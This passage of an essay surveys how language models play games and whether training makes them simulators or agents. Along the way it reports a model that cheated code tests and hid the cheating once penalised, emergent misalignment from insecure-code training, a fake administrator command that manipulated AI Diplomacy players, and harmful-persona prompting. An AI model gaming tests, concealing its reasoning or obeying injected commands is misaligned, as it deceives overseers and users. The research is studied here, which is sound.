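A majority vote won't pick a brilliant move that almost nobody considers. If one player in a hundred would sacrifice the queen and half would castle, lowering the temperature makes the sacrifice even rarer. More generally, people don't make superhumanly clever moves, so a model that predicts people accurately gives those moves very little probability. On this view, imitating humans yields human cleverness at best, perhaps with fewer slips. Reinforcement learning can go further because it scores moves by their results, but the extra skill doesn't come from prediction.

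Rare human skill may be hard to learn too. Raising the probability of a master's move from 0.2 to 0.9 reduces the loss on that token by about 1.5 nats, but if only one token in a million is such a move, the average loss falls by just 0.0000015 nats per token. A reduction of 0.001 nats on a word that makes up one token in a hundred would lower the average by more than six times as much. A network with limited capacity will therefore tend to learn the common word first. A training set of ten trillion tokens would still contain ten million of the masters' moves, so a larger network might learn them as well. This is one reason to expect the ceiling to rise with scale, and to rise sooner for well-documented games than for obscure ones.

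A user may not be able to draw on a model's ability, even if that ability is exceptional. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a central problem in getting useful work from a model that predicts what text would appear in the world. The researchers gave a version of GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", where alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The model began by saying that there was no single solution and went on to discuss what one might involve. The researchers observe that a document with that title would probably do the same.

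They then added "ARC Technical Report" to the heading, which attributes the document to an AI safety research group. This time the model wrote that the document presented a full solution, and outlined its contents. The new heading made the document more confident, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that they couldn't tell whether it was the model's best attempt. The model had also gone through post-training, which makes the result harder to interpret as pure prediction.

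Claiming that the text comes from a more advanced future isn't enough either. Hubinger and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 tended to write as if it were the present even when they gave it a later date, and they weakly suspect that it treated such text as fiction. That would be a reasonable prediction, since every document in its training data that claimed to be from 2050 was written earlier. They argue that if a model predicts only what people could plausibly write now, a prompt can't draw out an ability that nobody now has, however capable the model is.

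Chess partly avoids this problem because superhuman players already exist and their games are recorded. Hubinger and colleagues consider what a model should infer from the description "an exceptionally strong chess game". In 1990, the players were most likely exceptional humans, but in 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly involved a computer. A model trained on enough engine games could therefore simulate a player stronger than any human without going beyond its data. If a prompt asks for abilities that no human could have, Hubinger and colleagues expect the model to predict that the author is an AI system, which they consider dangerous because that system might be hostile. They suggest asking for gradually more exceptional performances and stopping when the results no longer improve.

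A model may be able to simulate players who are better than an ordinary human but no better than the best conceivable one. Hubinger and colleagues note that a model can solve problems step by step that it couldn't solve in a single run of the network. A simulated chess player who writes out the consequences of six candidate moves may therefore beat one who answers at once, even if neither has any insight that a person lacks. Showing skill in the prompt, as well as describing it, probably also helps. Twenty random moves made Karvonen's networks play like weak players, so twenty strong moves should be better evidence of a strong player than the word "genius".

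A language model has no record of superhuman play in Conquer Europe to learn from. If the user asks for the greatest strategist who ever lived, the model will most likely base her on a strategist from a novel or a popular history. She may write magnificent letters, predict France's every move and reveal a plan that nobody suspected. The plan will probably work, because such plans usually work in those stories and the same network writes the referee's rulings.

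## How well have language models played games so far?

A language model that referees its own game can rule in its own favour, so its wins are poor evidence of skill. Measuring how well it plays requires something else to enforce the rules. Researchers have done this for noughts and crosses, chess, Diplomacy, Civilization and some wargames, usually by connecting the model to a program that describes the position and checks each move.

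### Noughts and crosses

Liga and Pasetto (2023), in *Testing spatial reasoning of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 2 play tic-tac-toe against a program that plays perfectly. They also tried four other models, which couldn't follow the instructions. The program always moved first. The prompt listed the eight winning lines and told the model to report, after every move, which squares were taken and which lines were still open to each side. On the ordinary board, the three models lost 11 of 12 games, and Claude 2 drew the other.

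Liga and Pasetto also varied the message that announced the program's move. The basic version gave only the number of the square. The others added a request for the best possible move, a threat to erase the model if it didn't win, or an insult calling it a stupid bot. Claude 2 got its draw when asked for the best possible move, which would be expected if that wording led it to simulate a better player. But each model played only one game with each wording, so the draw could easily be luck. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also tended to pick the same square regardless of the wording. The models didn't last longer in games where their lists of open lines were more accurate.

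*Who is a Better Player* (2025) describes a game in which Gemini 2.0 Flash missed an immediate win and its opponent, GPT-4o, made a move that neither won nor blocked. *TTT-Bench* (2025) tested open models on positions that called for a winning move, a block or a fork (a move that makes two threats at once). On the first of its four variants of the game, Alibaba's QwQ-32B found 98 per cent of the wins, 96 per cent of the blocks and 82 per cent of the forks, compared with 85, 53 and 54 per cent for the preview version of the same model. Both versions have 32 billion parameters, so the improvement didn't come from a larger network.

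*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) reports the most recent results. Nine models each played 100 games against a perfect opponent, moving first in half of them, and could at best draw each game.

| Model | Draws | Losses | Games ended by an illegal or unreadable move |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 76 | 22 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 91 | 9 | 0 |
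| GPT-OSS 120B | 80 | 12 | 8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 84 | 16 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96 | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 91 | 9 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro played perfectly, but most of the other models lost games that a careful ten-year-old would draw. GPT-5.4 even lost one of its 100 games against an opponent that chose squares at random. Illegal moves have become rare, though GPT-OSS 120B made more of them against a weaker opponent, where they ended 23 of its games. Rada and Lisý suggest that this is because a weaker opponent leads the game into positions that seldom occur in the training text, while a perfect one keeps to familiar lines of play.

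They also tested whether the models were just remembering the game. In one disguised version, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is equivalent to noughts and crosses, because the numbers fit on a 3 × 3 grid where every line adds up to 15. A harder version adds 5 to every number. On this version, GPT-5 nano's share of optimal moves fell from 88 to 79 per cent, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's rose from 96 to 99 per cent. Gemini's reasoning mentioned noughts and crosses in only about a quarter of cases. Some models can therefore play well without naming the game, although they may still recognise it.

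Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four, was much harder. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each won all ten games against a random opponent and lost all ten against a program that judges moves by playing out thousands of random games. They lost after about ten moves of their own, whereas a perfectly played game lasts 41 moves, counting both players. Good play at noughts and crosses therefore doesn't guarantee good play at a slightly larger game, though newer models have appeared since.

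### Chess

*The Chess Transformer* (2020) reported that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could produce plausible chess after training on records of games, without being programmed with the rules. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) measured the strength of several language models by having each play 32 games against eight chess engines. The paper's own model, Queen, reached a rating of 2697 on the Lichess scale, where about 99.6 per cent of players are rated below 2500.

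In the Elo system, a player rated D points above an opponent should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. The paper gives Queen an expected score of 97.4 per cent against a model labelled Sol, presumably OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 94.6 per cent against a Gemini model. Solving for D gives gaps of about 630 and 500 points, which puts Sol near 2070 and Gemini near 2200. Thirty-two games give only a rough rating, but both models seem to be well above the 1550 to 1900 range that covers most players in Karvonen's Lichess data.

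How well a model plays chess can also depend on its prompt. Karvonen's networks played much worse when the transcript opened with 20 random moves. Stating the players' skill has had less effect than revealing it through moves, at least in an early test. *ChessGPT* (2023) put different Elo ratings into the prompts of a language model trained on chess, and the model's scores for choosing moves barely changed. The paper suggests that the model had learned one average way of playing for all ratings.

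### Diplomacy and Civilization

In Diplomacy, seven powers compete for 34 supply centres, and a player needs 18 to win. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents software that lets ordinary chat models play without any training for the game. Each turn, the software gives the model a text description of the board, a list of every legal move, its goals, its relations with the other powers and its private diary. The models exchange messages, then submit orders simultaneously, and a conventional program works out the results.

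Each model in the main comparison played France in 20 games, against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. Games ended by 1925 at the latest. The score was

last year in play + supply centres held + years left until 1925 if France had won.

The first term of the score counts a winner as being in play until 1925, so France got the same first term for surviving until then as for conquering Europe. The score therefore rewards cautious play as well as winning.

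Larger models generally scored higher, with OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 at the top and the 24-billion-parameter models at the bottom, though many of the differences were within the margin of error. The models also made many elementary mistakes. The game program rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of their orders, even though the prompt listed the legal moves.

Negotiation may have held o3 back. It outscored Kimi K2 by 3.1 points without messages but by only 0.65 points with them, a difference that could be chance. Duffy and colleagues had noticed that o3 stayed on good terms with other powers even as its army grew, and they suggest that this made it less likely to take its allies' territory.

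To measure honesty, one copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises in France's messages and another judged whether France's next orders kept them. Four models broke between 35 and 51 per cent of their promises on average. They most often broke promises to support another power's units or join an attack, at rates of 60 to 78 per cent. Some of this was probably treachery, but the judge also counted failures to act, so a France that meant to help but wrote an invalid order could be recorded as breaking its promise. Promises of support need precise orders, which may be one reason why models broke so many of them.

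Another experiment in the study gives more direct evidence of whether the model replies as the ruler or as an assistant. Every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and Turkey had one round of negotiation to change their minds. In one version, Turkey's messages could include a fake administrator's command telling the recipient to obey and reply "Yes, my liege". This improved the other powers' attitudes in about 31 per cent of attempts. In the game, an administrator has no authority over the Austrian government. The command probably worked because the assistant was trained to follow instructions, with the ruler's interests playing little part in the reply.

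There is less evidence from Civilization, a series of computer games in which players develop a country over thousands of years. In *CivBench* (2026), language models play Civilization VI by reading text descriptions of the game state and making tool calls, which are structured requests that a program carries out. Models from four families completed 23 valid games, too few for a stable ranking according to the paper. *SAGA* (2026) uses CivRealm, a similar game, and focuses on the software around the model. Its system turns the map into sentences about distances and threats, gives separate plans to six controllers for areas such as technology and war, and writes down lessons after each game. It got a higher average score than five other systems based on language models, and on all four maps its fifth game went better than its first.

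### Wargames

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is the study most like Conquer Europe. In each simulation, a single language model played all eight nations, with a separate prompt for each. The nations were named after colours, and their histories were loosely based on those of real countries. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation wrote private reasoning and then chose from 27 actions, ranging from disarmament to nuclear attack. GPT-3.5 served as a separate "world model", which summarised the consequences for everyone. It had less power than the referee in Conquer Europe, because fixed rules determined how each action changed quantities such as military strength.

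Rivera and colleagues scored every action by severity. De-escalation counted as −2, ordinary business 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and nuclear escalation 60. The next table shows results from ten simulations per model in a neutral scenario, where no nation had attacked another beforehand.

| Model | Violent actions, excluding nuclear | Nuclear actions | Average escalation score |
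|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 9.78 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.00% | 0.21% | 20.87 |
| Claude 2 | 0.03% | 0.00% | 4.79 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 2.58% | 0.20% | 4.44 |
| GPT-4 base model | 5.65% | 7.08% | 19.10 |

All the models escalated at the start, and none of them showed a significant fall in escalation over the two weeks. They also tended to build up their armies, although they could have disarmed. Escalation sometimes came suddenly, with a score rising by more than half in one turn. (GPT-3.5 has the highest average score despite its few nuclear strikes because its nations took about twice as many actions as the base model's.)

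The base model is the most interesting case for the simulator view because it had learned only to predict text. It launched nuclear strikes far more often than any other model, and once explained, "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues suggest that models may lean towards escalation because writing on international relations is mostly about how conflicts escalate. The base model may also have treated a document with eight armed nations and a menu of attacks as the start of a thriller, where a nuclear strike would be expected. Nobody has tested either explanation. The base model also received less of the game's history, to fit its shorter context, so its results aren't fully comparable with the others. Still, the gap between 7 per cent and zero suggests that post-training can greatly change the players a model produces.

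A good simulator should also act differently when the prompt describes different leaders, but *Human vs. Machine*, by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, found little sign of this. It compared 107 national security experts, playing in teams, with teams simulated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a crisis near Taiwan. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of 21 actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for 8. But describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, and their discussions were implausibly harmonious.

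*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* reports the opposite. Two simulated leaders disputed a province, and another copy of the model decided the outcomes of their plans. When both leaders were doves, war broke out in 1 of 20 runs. It broke out in 4 when one was a hawk and in 14 when both were. The increase from 1 to 14 is almost certainly not due to chance, though the increase from 1 to 4 could be.

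The two set-ups differ enough to explain much of the disagreement. Lamparth and colleagues had one model write the conversation of a whole six-person team and choose the team's response from a fixed list of actions, under orders from a president. The other study gave each leader a separate prompt, free choice of action and a goal that mentioned war. Doves were told to avoid war "at all costs", while hawks were told to pursue their aims even if that meant starting a war. So the hawk results show that models can follow an explicit goal. In the team study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed at a harder test of simulation, which was to work out how a pacifist would behave at a meeting.

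### Can a strong model play badly on request?

A good simulator should be able to play the small child as well as the careful player, failing to block about as often as real children do and in the same kinds of position. Chess is convenient for testing this because players have ratings, and several teams have built models that take a rating as input. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes Allie, which receives both players' ratings before the first move. The model in *UniMaia* (2026) accepts descriptions in plain English, such as "a beginner" with a certain rating. It generally predicts strong players' moves more accurately than weak players' moves, because strong players are more consistent. For weak players, it therefore makes more sense to judge a simulator by whether it makes each kind of mistake about as often as they do.

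In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied what changes inside Maia-2 when someone lowers its rating setting. Maia-2 is a network that predicts human chess moves for 11 rating bands, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. The researchers collected more than a million positions in which it blunders at the lowest setting but finds the best move at higher ones. The network's weights and the board stay the same, so only the requested skill level can account for the difference.

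A low rating might remove information about threats from the network's activations, or it might only change how the network uses that information. Jiao and colleagues trained linear probes to detect 172 chess concepts, such as an attack on a particular piece, in the activations. The probes were about 96 per cent accurate, and their accuracy hardly varied with the rating. This alone is modest evidence that the information remains at low ratings, since the network receives the whole board as input and some of these concepts may be easy to read from it at any rating.

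The second experiment is more convincing. The researchers retrained only the last layer, which turns the activations into moves and holds 8.2 per cent of the network's parameters. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves on new positions rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. The starting figure was low partly because the researchers chose positions where the model blunders. But most of the gain remained when they trained the new layer only on activations from the highest rating and applied it at the lower ones. The activations must therefore have contained the information needed for the better move even when the model was playing like a beginner. Strengthening internal features linked to the relevant concepts also raised the share, to 42.7 per cent, compared with 16.3 per cent for random features.

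This evidence suggests that a simulated beginner can make the same mistakes as a real one for a different reason. A child may overlook the threat to her bishop, but Maia-2 represents the threat internally and still predicts the blunder. We would expect this if the network and the player it simulates have different abilities. However, Maia-2 is a specialised model trained to match players of every rating, while post-training usually pushes a chat model towards a single competent assistant.

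Chat models seem to have trouble simulating weakness, at least outside board games. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, describe a model that was supposed to be a six-year-old but, when asked for the melting point of iron, answered 1,538 degrees Celsius. Researchers who use language models to simulate school pupils have similar worries. *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* (2026) calls for simulated pupils that keep particular weaknesses while retaining other skills, so that trainee teachers can practise on them, and warns against pupils that turn into "uniformly capable assistants". A review by Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla (2025), *Simulating Students with Large Language Models*, raises the concern that simulated learners may be too ideal and too similar to one another.

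If the same thing happens in games, a chat model asked to play O as a small child might talk like a child but block every threat. Or it might exaggerate the role and miss every threat, which would be equally unlike a real child. One could test this by having the model play several hundred games as a six-year-old and several hundred as a ten-year-old, then comparing how often it misses blocks with how often real children of those ages do. A model that matched the children at both ages would be a better simulator than one that drew every game, even though it would do worse in Rada and Lisý's table.

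### What explains the improvement?

In noughts and crosses, language models drew one of 12 games in 2023, and the best model drew all 100 of its games in 2026. Several other things changed over the same period, so we can't conclude from these results alone that models have become better at simulating good players.

Some models learn games through reinforcement learning. *GIFT* (2026) uses noughts and crosses as a training environment, partly because a program can easily check whether a move is legal. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a commercial model has had this kind of training. The clearest figures come from chess, where Queen's rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over seven rounds of iterative search distillation, which trains a model on the results of searching through possible moves. The 915-point gain came from learning which moves are good and did not require a better understanding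 of how people play.

Current models also write more before they move. Rada and Lisý set their models to high reasoning effort where they could. GPT-5 nano plays noticeably worse at medium effort than at high, even though its weights are the same. In 2023, GPT-4 and Claude 2 had no comparable private reasoning and had to keep a running list of open lines while they played.

The software that presents the game can matter even more. Rada and Lisý also connected GPT-5 nano to a memory of past games of noughts and crosses. Their first version never drew against the perfect opponent, mostly because the model's moves were invalid or the program couldn't read them. A sturdier version drew 82 per cent of its games, and one that also extracted lessons from finished games drew 87 per cent. From the first version's results alone, GPT-5 nano would have seemed unable to play the game.

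Changing the prompt had a similar effect in Diplomacy. Models often ordered their armies to stay where they were, so Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions to demand attack, telling the models that their units were "conquistadors, not castle guards". Devstral-Small, playing France, then won 9 games out of 10, up from 3. The simulator view can easily explain this, since the new prompt describes a bolder ruler. But the prompt also contained practical advice and examples of correct orders, and the models' orders succeeded more often as a result. Some of the gain therefore came from better instructions, which would have helped whatever character the model was simulating.

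Duffy and colleagues' results don't quite support their conclusion that strategic reasoning emerges naturally from large-scale language modelling, without specialised training. The models had no special training for Diplomacy, but they were post-trained chat models, and some, such as o3, had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. Crediting language modelling alone would require evidence from base models playing in the same software.

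We therefore don't know how much of the improvement in commercial models comes from better simulation. The published benchmark scores can't be used to work this out, because they mostly measure how well the default player does. A fairer test would give base models of several sizes the same description of the board, allow no private reasoning, and vary only the player described in the prompt. As simulation improved, the simulated masters should play better and the simulated beginners' mistakes should become more like those of real beginners.

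Karvonen's pair of chess networks comes closest to such a test. Both learned only to predict the same human games, and the larger one beat Stockfish more often. Better prediction can therefore produce a stronger player without rewards or tools. It probably also contributes to the commercial models' results, but its effect would be hard to isolate even with perfect records, because their reinforcement learning builds on what they learned from predicting text.

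## Does training for reward turn the model itself into an agent?

Janus's argument that a base model isn't an agent depends on the fact that pretraining never rewards a token for what it leads to. Reinforcement learning can, and most chat models have been trained with some of it, so the argument doesn't automatically apply to them.

*Simulators vs Agents* (WillPetillo and colleagues, 2025), a sequence of forum posts, describes real AI systems as blends of tool, agent and simulator, in proportions that depend on their training. People who accept this can still disagree about what reward does to a language model. On one view, which we call the selection view, the model still simulates, and training only determines which character it plays. On the optimiser view, training builds an agent that uses the simulator for its own purposes. On the fusion view, enough training for reward merges the model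 with its character until distinguishing the two explains little.

### What earns the reward

When developers train a model on human preferences, people compare replies, and the replies they prefer score higher. If a user proposes noughts and crosses, most people would prefer a reply that makes one move over one that plays both sides or turns into a forum thread. Over many such comparisons, training favours one kind of speaker, the assistant character.

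Training on tasks can base the reward on the result, regardless of what anyone thinks of the reply. A program could play X and award 1 point if O wins, 0.5 for a draw and 0 if O loses. That score then applies to everything the model wrote on O's turns, including any private reasoning.

WillPetillo and his colleagues suggest that whether training turns a model into an agent depends most on the gap between an action and its feedback. The longer or more uncertain the gap, the more a network gains from planning ahead, understanding its situation and influencing its surroundings. A rater judges a chat reply soon after the model writes it, whereas a score for Conquer Europe might arrive only after forty turns. Task rewards should therefore push a model harder towards agency than ratings of single replies do. They present this as an intuition rather than a measured result.

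### A copied grandmaster and AlphaZero

The sequence uses chess to distinguish an agent from a simulation of one. Suppose that one network learns to predict grandmasters' moves and another learns by reinforcement learning to win, as AlphaZero did. In most positions, both will look like players who want to win, but they will differ where grandmasters tend to make mistakes. If grandmasters who are short of time make a tempting but losing capture 30 times in 100 (an invented figure), the predicting network should give that capture a probability of 0.3, because that minimises its log loss. AlphaZero tries to win from every position, so its training would push the probability of the capture towards zero.

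Marks and colleagues point to earlier work in which networks with random starting weights reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go without seeing any human games. These networks had no characters for training to select, so reward alone can produce an agent. But a chat model can already simulate grandmasters, beginners and many other people before reinforcement learning starts, which makes the effect of reward much less clear.

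### The case for selection

On the simplest version of the selection view, a GPT model can only simulate characters. If training penalizes it for simulating bad ones, it simulates good ones, and eventually only the helpful assistant. The assistant's statement that it is a language model is, on this view, a line of dialogue, just as a threat from Darth Vader would be. If training had made Vader the default character, the model would instead generate claims to be Vader.

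Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe a shift in opinion about the characters that language models produce. The early simulator framework treated these characters as short-lived products of role-play. A newer view holds that post-training shapes one lasting persona, and that the model by default predicts what this persona would do.

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues is the most developed account of this kind. It treats each training example as evidence about the assistant, and predicts that rewarding a reply to a prompt will make the assistant more like the sort of character who would reply that way. Marks and colleagues expect this because a helpful, knowledgeable person could say nearly everything developers want from an assistant, and the network can already predict such people. Adapting that ability is a smaller change than building a new agent.

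*R²A* (2026) in effect applies the formula for a weighted set of players to whole replies:

P(reply | x) = Σ q(z | x) × P(reply | x, z), summed over all personas z,

where x is the context and any description of a persona, and q(z | x) is the probability that the model selects persona z. Training can change which persona the model selects, how well it plays that persona, or both.

Some methods of reinforcement learning fit the selection view almost exactly. They penalise the model for producing text that was unlikely before this training began, and so maximise the average of

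R(text) − β log [P_θ(text) / P₀(text)],

where P₀ stands for the earlier probabilities and β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible result is

P*(text) = P₀(text) × exp(R(text)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the earlier model as the prior and the reward as evidence about which texts to expect.

Suppose the earlier model gives equal weight to the careful player and the small child, so that O blocks with probability 0.575, and suppose a block earns a reward of 1. With β = 1, the probability of a block rises to 0.79. With β = 0.2, it rises to 0.995. Even the careful player normally blocks only 90 per cent of the time, so this training does more than select her. Formally, O is still a mixture of the two players, with a weight of only 0.78 on the careful player, but it keeps almost exclusively the occasions on which they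 block. Someone watching the game couldn't tell this O from an agent whose goal is to block. Under this formula, the selection view is therefore informative when training is gentle, but not very informative when it is intense. Actual training may also stop well short of the best possible result, or use no penalty at all.

### The case for an optimiser

Bereska and Gavves regard models trained on prediction as simulators, but say agents may still emerge from them, including by design, through fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. *Simulators vs Agents* illustrates how this could happen with a conversation between a simulated chess grandmaster and an alien optimiser that only wants to win. At first the optimiser knows nothing, so it asks the grandmaster for a move and plays it. Later it asks for reasons, and begins to notice positions where the move a grandmaster would play isn't the move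 that wins. In the end it ignores the grandmaster's advice and uses only his knowledge of how the pieces move. *Simulators vs Agents* adds that real training needn't go through these stages in order.

It also speculates that the simulation would sit in the network's earlier layers and the agent in the later ones. In Jiao and colleagues' experiment with Maia-2, retraining only the last layer corrected most of the simulated beginners' blunders, which shows that something like this is at least possible. However, they trained that layer on the correct moves rather than on rewards for winning.

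The sequence's best evidence for agency comes from programming. Researchers rewarded a model for code that passed a set of tests, and sometimes the model cheated the tests instead of fixing the code, openly describing the cheating in its written reasoning. When the researchers also penalised it for reasoning about cheating, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. *Simulators vs Agents* treats this as clearly favouring the agent interpretation, because few characters in the training text would behave like that.

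The experiment doesn't seem to settle the question. It shows that reward can produce behaviour nobody asked for, but both views expect that. On the selection view, penalising a model for admitting that it cheats is evidence for a character who cheats and hides it, and such people appear in the training text.

Marks and colleagues describe a weaker form of the optimiser view, in which training adds only a simple mechanism for choosing between personas. If developers reward a model for keeping users engaged, it might learn to switch personas until one holds the user's attention, even though no persona is trying to do so. In noughts and crosses, the mechanism could replace the careful player with the small child whenever the user has lost twice in a row. The user would then win often enough to keep playing, though neither player would be losing on purpose.

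It is unclear how much training for reward can add to a pretrained model. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn new encryption schemes, and another in which small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire new skills. They expect that much more post-training will give non-persona agency more opportunity to develop. They also say that their account didn't seem to predict assistants' behavior any less well during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this is an impression from a company that builds such assistants.

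### The case for fusion

The fusion view treats selection and optimisation as stages of one process. A little reinforcement learning makes some characters easier to evoke and adjusts how the model plays them. With more training, parts of many characters may combine into a new agent, or one character may absorb the rest.

The formula for selecting personas shows what would then be lost. If q gives nearly all its weight to the same persona, z*, in every context, the sum has only one term left:

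P(reply | x) ≈ P(reply | x, z*).

At that point, saying that the model simulates z* adds nothing to a description of what the model does. AlphaZero is the extreme case, since nobody gains anything by calling it a simulator of a player who always tries to win. With a base model, the distinction between the model and the player it simulates is useful because a new description of O changes how O plays. If the fusion view is right, such descriptions should matter less as training for reward continues.

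### How firmly does training hold the assistant in place?

Several open models can still readily play other characters after post-training, which counts against the fusion view. For *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from lawyer to ghost. They recorded up to 1,200 replies per role and averaged the activations for the replies that fitted it. They then subtracted the average over all the roles from the average for the default assistant, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. The assistant lies near one end of the main line along which the roles differ, close to characters such as consultants and reviewers, while bards and ghosts lie towards the other end.

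The researchers then pushed the activations along this axis. When Qwen was asked about its origins while playing an economist, it normally said that Alibaba had developed it. When they pushed it away from the assistant end, it said it had been born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes made Llama and Gemma speak like mystics. Pushing base models towards the assistant end made them complete "My job is to" more often as a therapist or consultant would, which suggests that post-training built the assistant largely out of helpful people in the training text.

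Ordinary conversation can move a model along the axis as well. The models stayed close to the assistant when they discussed code, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. Prompts that gave the model a harmful persona obtained harmful answers 65 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent when the researchers asked the same questions without a persona. To counteract this, they set a minimum, τ, for the activations' position along the axis:

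h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0),

where h is the list of activations and v is the direction of the axis. The formula changes nothing while the model is assistant-like enough and otherwise moves it back to the minimum. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent without lowering performance on four tests of ability. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only loosely tethers a model to its persona.

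This is good evidence against complete fusion in these three models, but not much evidence either way about a hidden optimiser. The researchers found the axis by comparing roles and subtracting one average from the other, which would cancel out anything that stayed the same in every role, as a hidden optimiser might. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since used more reinforcement learning.

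### Narrow lessons with broad effects

If training selects a character, training the assistant on a narrow task should also change its behaviour in unrelated ways, because traits occur together. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found such an effect, now known as emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that they trained a language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. Such answers made up 20 per cent of its replies to eight selected questions and 6 per cent of its replies to a wider set of 48. When the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

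The selection view explains both results. A programmer who secretly puts security holes in someone's code is probably malicious in other ways, while one who writes them for a course is just being helpful. The effect is harder to explain if training installs only a narrow goal, since writing insecure code doesn't require admiring dictators. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained a model only on third-person stories about human characters. The assistant took on traits of characters it resembled, although the stories contained no direct evidence about the assistant.

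Nadaf tested the explanation in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He ran the model on the same text with two prompts, one calling the speaker dangerously reckless and the other calling the speaker careful. The differences between the activations defined a small set of directions for each of four subjects, and the four sets overlapped far more than expected by chance. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while removing these directions from its activations. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, whereas removing random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned.

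The result is less decisive than it looks, because removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data. It may have avoided broad misalignment because it learned so little. The security-course comparison also had an unexpected result in this model's answers. The versions trained on insecure code gave 1.8 to 5.2 per cent misaligned answers, while those trained on the same code presented as course material gave 4.5 to 8.0 per cent.

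Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, suggest that the training may also damage the model's ability to play characters at all. They fine-tuned four models on either insecure or secure code, then had another model score how aligned the answers were, out of 100.

| Model | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
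| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Every version also answered a questionnaire about morality as each of 100 characters. GPT-4o chose the lowest or highest rating 19 per cent of the time before fine-tuning, 48 per cent after training on secure code and 73 per cent after training on insecure code. The characters became cruder and contradicted themselves more often when they answered the same question again. Fine-tuning caused no detectable loss of general knowledge.

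Much of the inconsistency also appeared after fine-tuning on secure code, so the harmful content can't be its only cause. Still, the experiment shows that training can change how a model plays its characters as well as which one it selects. If the same happens in games, training the assistant on one narrow task could make both the careful player and the small child less lifelike, even though neither character was trained.

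These experiments trained models on example texts and stories, not on rewards, so they are indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. But Costa and Vicente cite a study of reinforcement learning for real products in which reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in its scoring, led to emergent misalignment. This is consistent with the idea that reward also teaches a model what kind of character it is playing.

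### Does the assistant influence other people's lines?

On a strict selection view, the assistant's preferences should affect only what the assistant says. Marks and colleagues tested this with a text in which a user promises Claude Sonnet 4.5 a probability problem if a coin lands heads and a request for help with poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The user then tosses the coin, and the text stops just before the result. Claude generated "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent, although it was continuing the user's words and the assistant's preferences can't affect a coin toss. The bias towards the preferred task appeared across 50 versions of the text, including versions in which tails led to that task. The base model behind Claude usually gave each result a probability of about 50 per cent.

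Post-training had therefore changed more than the text the model writes as the assistant. On the optimiser view, the network itself has acquired the assistant's preferences. A defender of selection can reply that the assistant's traits have spread to other parts of the text, or that the model has learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the assistant prefers. The spread of traits is also a small step towards fusion, because a trait that appears whichever character is speaking no longer belongs to just one of them.

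But much of the original simulator remains after training for reward. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, the model treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file instead of writing a poem, much as a base model might.

Conquer Europe offers a similar test, because the network that plays Austria also decides the weather. An experimenter could ask the model for the result of a storm that will sink either the French or the Austrian fleet, in games where the model plays Austria and in games where it plays France. If the model's own fleet usually survives in both cases, the storm is biased in the same way as the coin. The experimenter would need to run the same test on a base model, since events in stories about a ruler may turn out well for that ruler even without training for reward.

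### Model or persona?

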